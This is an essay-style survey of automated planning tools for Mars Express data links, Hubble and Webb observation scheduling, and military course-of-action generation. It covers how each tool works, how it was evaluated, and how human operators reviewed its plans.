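MEXAR2 first sets how much data to send from each store in each window. It starts with the housekeeping stores and searches for an arrangement that empties each in one dump. The science data must then fit into the remaining capacity.

For the science data, it solves a maximum-flow problem. Data flow from each instrument into its store, and from the stores to the downlink windows. Each window can carry at most its data rate multiplied by its length. Unsent data wait for a later window, up to the store's capacity. A standard algorithm finds the largest amount of data that can flow through the network. If this equals the amount to be sent, a plan exists that loses no data.

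If the flow falls short, MEXAR2 tries another arrangement of the housekeeping dumps. It always produces a plan, even if no arrangement saves all the data, and reports the losses it predicts. The remaining step, turning the amounts into commands, cannot fail.

Cesta and colleagues tested MEXAR2 on real mission data from four periods in the first half of 2005. In the hardest period, which lasted 31 days, the instruments produced enough data to fill 80% of the downlink capacity. MEXAR2 took 209 seconds to find a plan that lost no data. When the developers had it combine many small batches of data into larger ones, the time fell to 22 seconds and the longest daily plan shrank from 57 commands to 34. Shorter plans take less time to send to the spacecraft.

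MEXAR2 calculated the zero losses in these tests from predicted data volumes, so they don't show how much data the spacecraft actually lost. Combining batches also makes the calculation slightly less accurate, because MEXAR2 then treats some data as arriving later than it does.

### Two plans that send the same amount

Maximum flow alone cannot determine which plan to choose, as a small example shows. Store A has a capacity of 100 units, holds 60 and will gain another 60. Store B has a capacity of 80, holds 50 and will gain 40. One pass can return 50 units to Earth before the new data arrive.

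Without the pass, A would need room for 120 units and B for 90. The spacecraft therefore has to send at least 20 units from A and at least 10 from B. The operator can divide the remaining 20 units of the pass between them.

| | Send 40 from A, 10 from B | Send 31 from A, 19 from B |
|---|---|---|
| Store A afterwards | 80 of 100 (80% full) | 89 of 100 (89% full) |
| Store B afterwards | 80 of 80 (100% full) | 71 of 80 (89% full) |
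| Store B if its instrument produces 10% more than predicted | 4 units lost | 75 of 80, nothing lost |

Both plans return 50 units and lose nothing if the predictions are right, so a rule checker would pass either. But the first leaves B with no room for error. The second would still lose nothing if both instruments produced 18% more than predicted. An operator who knows that predictions can be off by 10% will probably prefer the second plan.

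There can be good reasons to choose differently. Suppose A's scientists need their data quickly to plan their next observation, and B's instrument produces data at a steady, predictable rate. Sending 38 units from A and 12 from B would be sensible, even though it would leave B's store almost full. Filling the stores to the same percentage also doesn't protect them exactly equally, whereas sending 32 units from A and 18 from B would let each instrument exceed its predicted data volume by 20%.

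MEXAR2's robustness setting addresses the same problem on a larger scale. It solves the flow problem repeatedly to lower the stores' peak fill levels, keeping a specified amount of space free in each store. This has no drawback in the example, but in a real plan, keeping the extra space free may delay an important instrument's data.

### What the operator sets and compares

The operator chooses the dates and enters how much data the stores already hold. The operator also sets the size and priority of each store, which stores need extra protection against overflow, and the shortest dump worth making, and can require a dump on a particular day or every day. MEXAR2 then calculates the whole plan.

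MEXAR2 keeps every plan for a given period in a table, together with the settings that produced it and several measures of its quality. An operator can plan the same two weeks with and without extra protection and compare the results. The daily plans in the tests averaged about 20 commands, few enough for a person to read in full. But it is hard to tell from a list of dumps how full each store will be at a given time, so ESA also built a separate program to display and check MEXAR2's results.

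Some problems can't be solved by changing the downlink plan. Suppose store B in the example will gain 65 units instead of 40. The spacecraft then has to send at least 35 units from B and 20 from A, which is more than the pass can carry, so the operator has to ask the scientists to move or shorten an observation. Because MEXAR2 could plan many days ahead in minutes, operators could find such problems early enough to negotiate. I think this was more valuable than fine adjustments to the settings, because it let operators change the observations the plan had to accommodate.

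Operators on Spirit and Opportunity avoided fully automatic plans, while those on Mars Express let the program draft the whole plan and then adjusted its settings. They probably differed largely because a few numbers, such as data lost, spare room and number of commands, describe most of what matters in a downlink plan but not in a plan for a rover's day.

### From unused prototype to daily use

Researchers at ISTC-CNR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council, delivered an earlier version to ESA in May 2002, before the spacecraft launched. They had neither data from the spacecraft nor a realistic simulation of its work, so they could not validate this prototype, called MEXAR. They later described it as a "nice demo", and nobody used it when the mission began. Rabenau and colleagues add that the operational requirements were incomplete and descriptions of the necessary interfaces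 were missing.

The researchers contacted the operators again in June 2004. By then the operators had real planning files, a list of constraints learned in flight, and far too much work. Three months later, the researchers had a version of their tool that could handle the real files. The team ran it alongside the existing procedure for another three months before adopting it as the main tool.

The researchers kept the file formats of the Visual Basic program, so the operators could switch to the new program without changing the rest of their work. Operators tested each new version and reported its faults, which the researchers fixed quickly. Usability tests showed that the program gave too little feedback, used terms that suited its developers better than its users, and lacked help screens. The researchers corrected the most serious problems and then watched real operators use the final version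 while thinking aloud.

The prototype displayed more of the solver's internal workings, partly to persuade operators to trust the approach. MEXAR2 had a more conventional interface. This suggests that by then operators' trust depended more on having seen the approach work, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the overloaded team had a strong reason to want the program to succeed. Cesta and colleagues say that MEXAR2's plans were better than those from the earlier tools, but they give no figures from the three-month comparison.

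### Who measured the savings

Rabenau and colleagues, a group of ESA staff, contractors and MEXAR2's developers, report that MEXAR2 cut the time spent on downlink planning by about 50% compared with the previous method. They attribute the saving partly to the display program. The developers say "up to 50%" in one article, and ESA says "over 50%" in a picture caption.

No source gives the hours worked before and after MEXAR2 was introduced, the number of operators or the length of the comparison. The baseline is also unclear. ESA's *Artificial intelligence boosts science from Mars* (2008) compares MEXAR2 with the "old manual method", but the method it replaced was already semi-automatic. A large saving is plausible, since the program removed the repeated adjustments and the overtime, but the exact figure is an estimate by people who built, commissioned or used the program.

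The evidence on data loss is weaker. Fred Jansen, ESA's mission manager for Mars Express, said that MEXAR2 had "largely eliminated" the loss of stored data, but ESA published no loss figures from before or after February 2005. A fair comparison would use the share of data overwritten in each period, in months with similar data rates. I still think losses probably fell, because MEXAR2 took account of when data arrived and the old program didn't.

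In *MEXAR2*, Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues (2007) also claim that the program significantly increased the amount of data the mission returned. But ESA had added ground stations, which increased the available downlink time, and the changing distance to Mars affects the data rate. Without a comparison that accounts for both, we can't tell how much of any increase was due to better planning.

### RAXEM plans the commands going up

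The success of MEXAR2 led ESA to ask the same researchers for a tool to plan uplink. They called it RAXEM, for "reverse of MEXAR". Operators had to send more than fifty files of commands to Mars Express each week, and each file had to arrive before its first command was due. The spacecraft's command queue had limited room, so operators could not send everything early. RAXEM scheduled each file and, where possible, reserved a backup window at another ground station.

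The operators started using RAXEM in late summer 2007. Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues estimate in *Continuous Plan Management Support for Space Missions* that it saved four to six hours a week, and elsewhere in the paper that it cut the work by a factor of four to six. Both estimates could be true if the work had previously taken five to seven hours a week. They also report that nobody had since missed a file or sent one twice by mistake. Before RAXEM, engineers occasionally made mistakes when copying long, similar file names into forms by hand.

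Checking a plan still took longer than generating it. RAXEM took the same time on easy and difficult problems, but operators needed longer to check the plan when uplink opportunities were scarce. When they replanned after adding or replacing a file, they spent most of their effort on checking, although they usually looked only at what had changed.

A second version, RAXEM 2, also warned operators of possible problems when they overrode its times. Bernardi, Cesta and Cortellessa report in *Deploying RAXEM 2* that these warnings sometimes prevented mistakes that would have made an uplink fail.

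People could still improve on RAXEM 2's plans. In one of Bernardi and colleagues' tests, six files had to be sent to the spacecraft in the first available window. The spacecraft normally confirms a file after processing its commands, but RAXEM 2 can save time by having it confirm as soon as the commands arrive. The program scheduled three files with the normal confirmation and two with the faster one, which left no room for the sixth. An operator could fix this by choosing the faster confirmation for the first three as well. RAXEM 2 did not find this solution because it relaxed requirements only for the file it was trying to place, not for those it had already scheduled. Users reported that it had not left out any files in real operations.

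### Could operators still plan by hand?

Users told RAXEM's developers that nobody had chosen to plan uplink by hand since the tool arrived. An experienced engineer could usually learn to use it within an hour. Someone who learns it that quickly may never learn how to build an uplink plan without it. The developers don't report testing whether operators kept that skill.

For downlink, the loss of manual skill may matter less, since fully manual planning had already proved unworkable. If MEXAR2 had stopped working, the obvious fallback would have been the Visual Basic program, probably with fewer observations. Operators still needed to understand the stores and passes well enough to recognise a bad plan. We don't know how well they kept that understanding.

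A fault in 2011 showed why knowledge of the spacecraft remains important. ESA's *Return to full science operations* (2012) explains that memory errors made the normal command queue unreliable, and ESA suspended science observations in October. The normal queue could hold thousands of commands, but its replacement held 117, and a single observation could need 50 or more. The control team got around this limit by loading prepared command procedures separately and using the short queue to start them. RAXEM 2's model of the queue would no longer have matched the spacecraft, so people had to devise a new way to command it before any program could plan for it. ESA doesn't say whether anyone adapted RAXEM 2 to the new method.

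ISTC-CNR's *TOOLS2* describes a contract to maintain and improve MEXAR2 and RAXEM 2 from the end of 2008 to the end of 2012, subject to yearly renewal. Mars Express was still fully operational in 2024, according to *Mars Express* (Cardesin-Moinelo, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024), but it is unclear whether its operators still use either tool.

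## Reviewing Hubble's schedule at yearly and weekly scale

Johnston's *Spike*, a progress report from late 1991, puts the number of Hubble Space Telescope observations at 10,000 to 30,000 a year, too many for anyone to read in full. A daily downlink plan for Mars Express had about 20 commands, so an operator could read all of it.

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore plans these observations in two stages. A long-range plan gives most observations a window of several weeks, and staff then build an exact schedule for one week at a time. SPIKE, the program used for the long-range plan, went into use shortly after Hubble's launch in April 1990.

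### Why a year of observations won't stay fixed

A reviewer who spent one minute on each of 10,000 observations would need about four working weeks, and many of the observations would have changed by then. Reviewing an air campaign plan poses a similar problem, with thousands of sorties and much less time.

Because of Hubble's orbit, even careful review can't make a timetable accurate to the minute many months in advance. The telescope circles Earth about every 95 minutes, and Earth blocks the view of a target for up to 40 of them. According to Miller's *Planning and Scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope*, the telescope also can't point too close to the Sun, the Moon or Earth's bright edge, and its roll angle has to keep power and temperature in balance. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere varies, so nobody can predict Hubble's exact position along its orbit more than a few months ahead.

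Many observations also depend on each other. An astronomer studying a variable star may need several at set intervals, so delaying the first delays the rest.

Johnston reports that the institute had expected about 10% of observing proposals to change after submission, but the real figure was closer to 100%. Hubble's main mirror turned out to have the wrong shape, and nearly every instrument behaved unexpectedly in some way. When astronomers revised a program in response, staff had to plan it again from the start.

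### How SPIKE scores each week

Before SPIKE receives a proposal, another program groups the exposures into scheduling units. Each unit averages about five exposures, which the telescope makes one after another. SPIKE scores the possible start times for each unit with a suitability function, as Miller and Johnston explain in a 1991 paper. A score of 0 rules out a time, 1 is the normal score, and scores in between mean a time is possible but less desirable.

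Each constraint has its own score, and SPIKE multiplies them. Here is an invented example for one observation:

| Week | Stray light | Roll angle | Distance from the Sun | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Week 1 is impossible because its Sun score is 0 and the scores are multiplied together. Week 2 is possible but scores only 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, so SPIKE would favour week 4.

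This puts hard limits and human judgements into the same form. Unlike a MAPGEN operator, a Hubble planner could lower the score of an unwelcome week. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and it is hard to say whether an awkward roll angle deserves 0.5 or 0.7. The scores are also multiplied together, so five small objections at 0.8 each give 0.33, which is worse than a single serious objection at 0.4. SPIKE's screen showed the separate constraints behind each observation's score, so a planner could at least see which ones had lowered it.

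Some constraints link two observations. For example, observation B may have to come at least 90 days after observation A. Once A is scheduled for week 10, SPIKE sets B's suitability to 0 until the end of week 22. If B's target is visible only up to week 20, putting A in week 10 makes B impossible. SPIKE propagates the consequences of each decision in this way, as MAPGEN did.

SPIKE also works out indirect ordering constraints in advance. If A must precede B and B must precede C, it records that A must precede C. *Minimizing Conflicts* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1992) explains that this gives the program a more accurate count of the conflicts in a schedule, which it needs for its search.

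### Starting with a bad schedule and repairing it

SPIKE's main search method starts with a complete trial schedule that may break constraints, and then repairs it. Many planners instead add one activity at a time and keep the schedule valid throughout.

Suppose each week has room for one observation. Observation A can go in week 1 or 2, B in week 2 or 3, and C only in week 2. The trial schedule puts A in week 1 and both B and C in week 2. Moving B to week 3 resolves the conflict. Copilot, Perseverance's ground scheduler, never moves an activity it has already placed, so it would have left C out if it had placed B in week 2 first.

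The full procedure, as Johnston describes it, has four steps:

1. Build the trial schedule, starting with the observations that have the fewest good options. Put each one in the week with the fewest conflicts, and use suitability to break ties.
2. Pick the observation with the most conflicts and move it to the week where it has the fewest. Repeat until the schedule works or the program has used up a set amount of effort.
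3. Remove observations that are still in conflict, taking into account their priority, number of conflicts and suitability.
4. Fill any gaps with observations that are still waiting.

Staff typically ran this search many times and kept the best schedule. Step 3, which removed observations, was unavoidable because the institute deliberately accepted about 30% more observations than would fit. Johnston calls the removal method "rather simple" and says it had been little studied. Yet an astronomer whose observation was removed would probably care more about that step than about the rest of the search.

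Speed was the main reason for this work. Minton and colleagues cite an estimate that an earlier system, written with traditional programming methods, would have taken more than three weeks to schedule one week of observations. In Miller and Johnston's tests, SPIKE could create a multi-year schedule of 1,000 scheduling units, or about 5,000 exposures, in less than an hour. Those tests used a neural network and an early version of the repair method. A later version ran about ten times as fast as the network, partly because it used a different programming language.

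Minton and colleagues also suggest that people may find repaired schedules easier to understand, because human schedulers at JPL worked in much the same way. They did not test this. It is plausible, since "we moved B to make room for C" is easy to follow, but a schedule that has gone through hundreds of repairs may have no short explanation.

The test results are also little evidence of how SPIKE performed in daily use. During Hubble's first round of observations, staff scheduled mostly by hand, using SPIKE's displays to find times with high suitability. By late 1991 the institute had used SPIKE to generate a true long-term schedule only once. The mirror problem had left too few programs ready to schedule, so staff mainly used SPIKE to choose observations about two months ahead.

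### Why fixed weeks failed

At first, SPIKE's long-range plan assigned each scheduling unit to a week, and staff used a second program, SPSS, to arrange that week in detail. Often some units did not fit. Sponsler and Johnston had foreseen several reasons for this in 1990, in *An Approach To Rescheduling Activities Based On Determination of Priority and Disruptivity*. SPIKE could treat radiation belts and relay satellite contacts only as averages, because nobody knew the telescope's exact position so far ahead. The orbit or the operating rules might have changed since SPIKE made its plan. SPSS also placed observations one at a time, so an early choice could block a later one.

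A unit that didn't fit left a gap, which took extra work to fill. The institute responded by assigning more observations to each week than the week could hold. In 1991 it aimed to exceed capacity by about 20%, but Miller reports that in practice the excess had to be about 100%, or twice as many observations as would fit. Half of them then had to move to other weeks, so an astronomer told to expect data from week 30 had little reason to rely on that date.

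Moving even one observation could disturb others. Sponsler and Johnston tested this on only one small problem, with 30 scheduling units and 60 weeks. They measured disruption from 0, when nothing else moved, to 1, when everything moved or something lost its place in the schedule. A quick search for a new position caused an average disruption of 0.14. An exhaustive search reduced that to 0.04 but needed far more computing.

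### Windows of several weeks

To solve this, the institute now gives each observation a plan window in the long-range plan instead of a specific week. The window is a period when staff will do their best to schedule the observation. Windows overlap, so each week has more candidates than places without anyone deliberately overfilling it.

A Hubble plan has 2,000 to 2,500 visits over about 18 months, or about 30 a week, according to Adler's *Science Planning and Scheduling in the Multi-Mission Era* (2019). A visit typically lasts one to five orbits. If every visit had a four-week window, about 120 windows would cover any given week. Some of those visits would already have taken place, but the schedulers would still have plenty to choose from. If a visit didn't fit, they could usually delay it a week without breaking any promise to the astronomer.

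In the institute's initial studies, more than 95% of observations took place within their windows, even when the windows were only four weeks long. Miller doesn't say how many observations the studies covered or how much the proposals changed in the meantime.

Giuliano, who described the system in 1997, argues for windows by comparing them with three alternatives. Scheduling one week at a time, with no long-range plan, would give astronomers no notice and might use up all the easy observations first. Scheduling the whole year in detail would be brittle, because changing one observation would mean rescheduling everything. The third alternative is to assign each observation to a single week. If the planner fills each week only to capacity, the schedulers may not have the right mix of observations to use the telescope efficiently. If it overfills the weeks, the leftover observations keep disrupting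 the long-range plan.

Giuliano reports that windows of four to eight weeks, with this division of labour, helped Hubble sustain an efficiency of over 50%, although pre-launch estimates had put the maximum at 35%. This comparison is weaker support for the approach than Giuliano's argument, because a pre-launch estimate is a poor baseline and he gives no efficiency figures for the old weekly system. He also mentions that some parts of the telescope performed better than expected, for example by acquiring targets faster, which would have raised efficiency under any planning method.

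### How windows contain an edit

In Giuliano's account, the long-range planner ran every night to incorporate the day's changes. It kept existing observation windows and looked for new ones only for observations that had none. MAPGEN's minimal perturbation served a similar purpose for rover plans.

The planner changed an existing window in two cases: when the first of several linked observations took place, because its date determined when the others could follow, and when an observation's constraints changed. The planner then checked how much of the window was still usable. Suppose a window covers weeks 10 to 15, a new constraint rules out weeks 10 and 11, and the threshold for keeping a window is one half. Two-thirds of the window remains, so the planner trims it to weeks 12 to 15 and leaves all other windows unchanged. If only week 15 remained, the planner would either plan the observation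 again from scratch or leave it without a window and flag it for staff.

The planner also kept the existing window if an observation's data caused an error or weren't ready. One faulty file therefore couldn't stop the nightly run or make an observation disappear from the plan. But an outdated window could look just like a good one to anyone who didn't read the warning flag beside it.

### What staff check and change by hand

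Nobody has to approve a fixed timetable for the year, because there isn't one. People inspect different things at each stage:

| Stage | What they look at | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| One astronomer's program | When each observation could run and what is preventing it | Exposures and constraints |
| Long-range plan | How full each period is, and clashes between observations with little flexibility | Windows and priorities |
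| Weekly schedule | Turns between targets, guide stars and satellite contacts | The choice and exact order of observations |

At the first stage, the software often checks people's work. SPIKE and the program that prepared its input found a number of scheduling problems in early proposals, often because an astronomer had accidentally made contradictory requests. The previous check had covered only things like spelling and format. By about 1994, the institute was developing new proposal software that would give astronomers essentially the same tools as its own staff, so that they could see the effects of their constraints.

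For the long-range plan, staff could lock observations in place so that SPIKE would not move them. They could also force an observation into the schedule and see which constraints it broke and which other observations were in the way. This suited the most common case, in which staff had to fit in one observation at a particular time and decide what to remove. MAPGEN's operators wanted the same kind of explanation but couldn't get it in a readable form.

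Adler describes three people who maintained the long-range plan in 2019 and changed it daily. They resolved conflicts between tightly constrained observations and asked the Hubble Mission Office about priorities when necessary.

Six others built the weekly schedules, starting work on each one 11 days before it began. They decided the order of observations within the week, which the long-range plan did not set. Each week had about 30 visits, few enough for them to think about each one. Ken Sembach, then head of the Hubble Mission Office, said in *Managing Hubble Science* that building the schedule was a full-time job for 15 people.

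Reviewers can miss a better way of planning even when they give schedules this much attention. In 2009, the long-range planning group changed how it handled observations that could continue while Hubble crossed the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region of strong radiation. The earlier schedules could all have been valid, but according to Adler, the change added three to four orbits of science a week, or up to 200 a year.

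### Planning Hubble and Webb in 2025

The institute now plans the James Webb Space Telescope's observations in much the same way. Reid (2025), in *Planning and Scheduling Observations with Hubble and Webb*, says that each long-range plan covers 12 to 18 months and typically takes at least ten weeks to build after astronomers hear that their proposals have succeeded. SPIKE could produce a trial schedule in under an hour in 1991, so computing time is unlikely to be the main reason a plan takes this long. Some observations go back and forth several times before staff can schedule them.

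Reid does not name the planning software. *The Planning and Scheduling of HST* (Taylor, Chance and colleagues, 2002) says that the systems of its day only "dimly" resembled those at launch, so the current systems may have little in common with the SPIKE of 1991.

For Webb, planners generally fill the long-range plan to about 80% of the available time, leaving room for observations that come up during the year. Astronomers whose windows fall late often ask for an earlier date. Staff consider this only for a compelling scientific reason, because the move would displace other observations and make the whole schedule less efficient, effects that an astronomer looking at a single program can't see.

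Windows don't help much when too many astronomers want the same part of the sky. *Resolving inherent planning and scheduling conflicts in HST's cycle 12* (Taylor, Jordan and colleagues, 2004) describes a year in which the institute had accepted several large programs with identical or neighbouring targets, which exposed weaknesses in how it built the plan. Reid reports that such concentrations still prevent every accepted observation from fitting into one year, and that some programs slip by a year or more.

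Urgent observations bypass most of this process. An observation needed within two to three weeks disrupts a schedule that staff are already preparing or the telescope is already carrying out. Responding within a week usually requires interrupting the telescope with new commands, and schedulers often have to work around the clock to rebuild the plan. Hubble recently began observing a possible kilonova, an explosion from merging stars, just under 24 hours after the request. The institute limits the number of urgent requests.

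### Failed observations and the loss of a gyroscope

A few percent of observations fail, according to Reid. If Hubble can't lock onto a guide star, for example, it skips that observation and continues with the next one on the schedule. Webb moves on to the next target it can observe, but it may sit idle if the next observation has to happen at a fixed time. About 30% of Webb's time goes to planets around other stars, and most of those observations are time-critical, so staff often have to revise the weekly schedule while it is running.

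An astronomer can ask to repeat a failed observation, and a review board generally agrees unless the program is more than 90% complete or the observing team caused the failure. Reid gives the example of a team entering the wrong coordinates for a target. Planning software is bad at catching this kind of mistake because the wrong patch of sky can be just as easy to schedule as the right one. Reid doesn't say how many failures come from such errors, or how many of the errors staff catch beforehand.

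A fault in the telescope can affect almost every window at once. On 24 May 2024, a problem with one of Hubble's three remaining gyroscopes, which it uses to point at targets, put the telescope into safe mode. NASA decided to operate with one gyroscope and keep another in reserve. Spaceflight Now reported that Hubble would reach only about half the sky at any given time, down from 85% or more, and that managers expected to schedule about 12% fewer than the usual 85 orbits a week. Teplitz (2025), in *Meeting of Hubble's Space Telescope Users Committee (STUC)*, gives the resulting rate as over 70 orbits a week, close to what managers expected.

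Many observations could no longer run as their astronomers had specified, so keeping existing windows was no longer enough. Within about a week of the announcement, STScI started contacting astronomers about revising their programs, according to its *Hubble Transition to Reduced Gyro Mode* (2024).

Reduced gyro mode also made the plan less fixed. STScI's *Reduced Gyro Mode Tips and Resources* tells astronomers that planning now extends over 24 months and that existing windows may move later. The time a target is visible varies from orbit to orbit, and before the change staff normally scheduled a program in the 30% of orbits that suited it best. An observation now normally has to fit into 70% of orbits, so astronomers get less exposure time but more chances to observe.

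## Judging computer-generated military courses of action

A military commander often has to commit a whole force to one plan, against an enemy who will try to make it fail, so staffs prepare several candidate plans, or courses of action, for the commander to choose from. Since the 1990s researchers have built programs for most steps of this work. Nobody carried out the resulting plans, so much of the evidence about their quality comes from officers who read them.

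### How a staff compares its options

Suppose a brigade, an army unit of several thousand soldiers, has to capture a bridge. It could attack along the northern road, attack along the southern road, or pretend to attack in the north while its main force goes south. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how a US Army staff examines such options. The commander typically provides at least three, each as a map sketch and a short written statement. A few officers then spend two to eight hours assigning tasks to units, choosing routes, and estimating losses and supplies.

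The officers also war-game each option by working through what the enemy might do. If the brigade has to cross a river in the south, enemy artillery may fire on the crossing, so the officers plan to have the brigade's own guns ready to fire back. They record the result in a synchronisation matrix, a table with times across the top and functions such as movement, intelligence and supply down the side. They present this analysis to the commander, who picks an option. Hill (2001) notes in *Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation* that the traditional process considers only a few friendly options against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous ones.

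Three programs from the 1990s and 2000s each took over a different step.

| Program | What it takes in | What it generates | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel | Terrain, intelligence and assumptions about the enemy | Every enemy layout that fits them | Sketches that the analyst can edit |
| FOX-GA | Terrain, available forces and six enemy plans | Thousands of friendly options | The best 10 to 20, chosen to differ from one another |
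| CADET | One option's sketch and statement | A plan of up to 500 actions | A synchronisation matrix or an animated map |

Software can also criticise options that people have written. *A knowledge acquisition tool for course of action analysis* (Barker, Blythe and colleagues, 2003) describes SHAKEN, a program that does this using knowledge it captures from experts.

### Weasel lists what the enemy might do

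Weasel's developers watched intelligence analysts and found that even experts overlooked relevant enemy options. The analysts struggled to keep track of every constraint, or held on to an assumption after the situation had changed. With Weasel, the analyst enters the enemy's mission and forces and ticks assumptions such as "the enemy will cover every avenue of approach". The program lists every arrangement of enemy units that fits. The analyst can untick an assumption to see which new arrangements appear.

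At the 2005 workshop that Ferguson and colleagues organised, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder reported a test with 18 members of the US armed forces. Five were experts with at least six years of experience, and 13 were intermediates. The researchers excluded people with less than a year's experience because such novices could not have done the task even with Weasel's help. Each participant worked on three scenarios, and two evaluators with Army experience scored the resulting sets of enemy options from 1 to 10.

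Weasel significantly improved the intermediates' scores, and with its help they did about as well as the experts. The experts' scores did not change significantly, although a group of five is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

In one scenario, Weasel's list was deliberately incomplete, omitting every option in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Average scores did not fall, but some participants left out the same options, which only one person did when working by hand. Hayes and colleagues give the number of these participants as three in one place and five in another. If it was five, they were three of the five experts and only two of the 13 intermediates. Experience therefore gave little protection against this form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself.

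The numbers are too small to show whether it is safer for people to write their own list before seeing Weasel's or to see Weasel's first. Four of the five had written their own list first, but two of the experiment's three procedures began that way. If the design was balanced, about 12 people wrote their own list first in this scenario and six saw Weasel's first, which would make the rates four in 12 and one in six.

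### FOX-GA searches for varied plans

*FOX-GA*, a 1998 paper by Hayes and Schlabach, describes a program that proposes courses of action for friendly forces. The program encodes each one as 36 bits, which record choices such as where each battalion goes and how the commander will use the reserve. About 45 billion of the possible combinations are valid plans, so the program can test only a tiny fraction of them.

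The program uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with random plans, combines pairs of them to make new ones, and occasionally changes a detail at random. It war-games each new plan against six scripted enemy plans and scores it on the average result, including the losses on each side and the ground gained. It keeps the better plans for the next round.

A search like this tends to end with many near-copies of one good plan, which gives a commander no real choice. To keep the plans varied, FOX-GA sorts them into families by how they distribute units among the avenues of approach. When two plans produce two new ones, it keeps the highest-scoring of the four and the highest-scoring plan from a different family. Suppose the four score 80, 78, 77 and 60, and only the last sends the main force north. Ranking by score alone would keep the plans scoring 80 and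 78, but FOX-GA keeps those scoring 80 and 60, so the commander gets a real alternative, though a lower-scoring one.

Averaging the results can hide a serious weakness. A plan that scores 90 against five enemy plans and 0 against the sixth averages 75, so it ranks above a plan that scores 70 against all six. The user can find the problem by replaying the battle on the map, but has to know which battle to replay.

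The user chooses three to five of the displayed plans to develop in detail and can overrule FOX-GA's scores. Hayes and Schlabach had shown the program to military users, whose reactions were promising, but had not yet measured how it affected their choices. At that time it handled only one scenario, a brigade attacking a battalion.

### CADET fills in the details

CADET, which the Carnegie Group began developing in 1996, leaves the choice of strategy to people. The user enters a sketch and statement that typically contain 2 to 20 high-level tasks. In about 20 seconds, the program expands these into detailed actions with times, routes, supplies and expected losses. The user then edits the plan or changes the sketch, and usually has a satisfactory version within 5 to 30 minutes.

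CADET follows each action with a likely enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction, then stops. Its developers found that a longer chain added detail without making the plan more useful. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the program can predict a reaction that a clever enemy would avoid, which would make a large part of the plan wrong.

Unlike MAPGEN, which could not work with a rover plan that contained a contradiction, CADET finishes the plan and highlights the problem, because a commander may be willing to accept the risk or know a way around it. Users could step through the planning about ten tasks at a time, but they typically did this only a few times before letting CADET generate whole plans at once.

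The program also corrects mistakes that people make. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) lists common ones, such as leaving units idle, assigning support from out-of-range units, and committing the same resources twice. Officers also tended to forget that drones need time to refuel. If a drone can watch a road for four hours and then needs four hours to return, refuel and fly back, continuous coverage takes two drones.

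### Nine officers grade the plans

To compare CADET with human staffs, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, for which they had the original sketches and the matrices the staffs wrote by hand. CADET expanded the same sketches, and a retired officer edited the results, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3% of the entries.

To disguise the plans' sources, the researchers then made two versions of each matrix, a neat one that looked machine-made and an untidy one with spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations. This produced 20 packages, ten from each source. Nine judges, mostly active-duty colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four packages from different scenarios without knowing their source. They graded correctness and completeness from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical of current practice. They also rated each plan against the Army's usual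 products, from "much worse" to "much better".

| Source of the plan | Neat version | Untidy version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | about 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| CADET with light editing | 4.4 | about 4.0 | 4.2 |

Kott and colleagues give the other four figures, and the two approximate ones can be calculated from them if both versions count equally. When all the plans were in the neat style, the staffs scored about half a point higher than CADET. Kott and colleagues point out that CADET scored 4.4 and the staffs 3.9 when each plan kept its original style, but that compares neat plans with untidy ones. Ground and colleagues report that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one.

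None of these differences is statistically significant, because individual grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. Nine judges graded four packages each, for a total of only 36 gradings, or about 18 for each source. With so few, either source could really have been a full point better. The experiment makes a very large difference in quality unlikely, but it does not show that the plans were equally good.

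The difference in time is much clearer. A CADET plan took less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of editing, or 0.4 person-hours. The staff plans took about 16 person-hours each, 40 times as many. People familiar with similar exercises estimated the staff figure, since nobody had recorded the actual hours. The CADET figure leaves out the time to enter the sketch, on the assumption that the staff would receive it in digital form.

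The judges graded only edited CADET plans, so we can't tell how much the retired officer's review improved them. A 20-minute review of a plan with 500 actions allows an average of 2.4 seconds for each. The officer may have corrected the few entries that mattered most, or missed others that the judges later marked down.

The disguise was also incomplete, because CADET's matrices were larger and more detailed than the staffs'. Some judges strongly disliked them because they thought officers had wasted time on excessive detail. The same plan might have received a better grade with a shorter display.

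CADET's developers had also adjusted its loss estimates to match what experienced officers expected. This made the results more acceptable to users, but it makes the judges' approval weaker evidence. If officers generally underestimate the losses in a river crossing, CADET and the judges may share the error. A rover's planner and simulator would likewise share an error if both used the same faulty heating table.

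### What grading on paper leaves out

A judge reading a matrix may notice that the artillery is out of range, but can't tell whether the enemy would fall for the fake attack in the north. Some officers also worried that computer-generated plans would be predictable. Grading plans from five different scenarios can't show whether they are. A better test would show an opponent several plans from the same program and ask them to guess the next one.

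Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, describe a more realistic trial of CADET, combined with tools for entering sketches and statements. Eight officers split into two groups of four, one planning by hand and the other with the software, and swapped methods the next day. War-gaming predicted roughly the same losses and mission times for both groups' plans, and the software seemed likely to save several hours of analysis. Rasch and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to give statistically valid results. They discussed the combined system again a year later in *Incorporating AI into military decision making*.

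The officers using the software changed only about 10 to 15% of the matrix entries, which Rasch and colleagues took as a sign that they agreed with the rest. But the officers had trouble understanding the matrix, even though they knew its format. They may have left some entries alone because they didn't understand them. Rasch and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for your own thinking but much less well for following someone else's.

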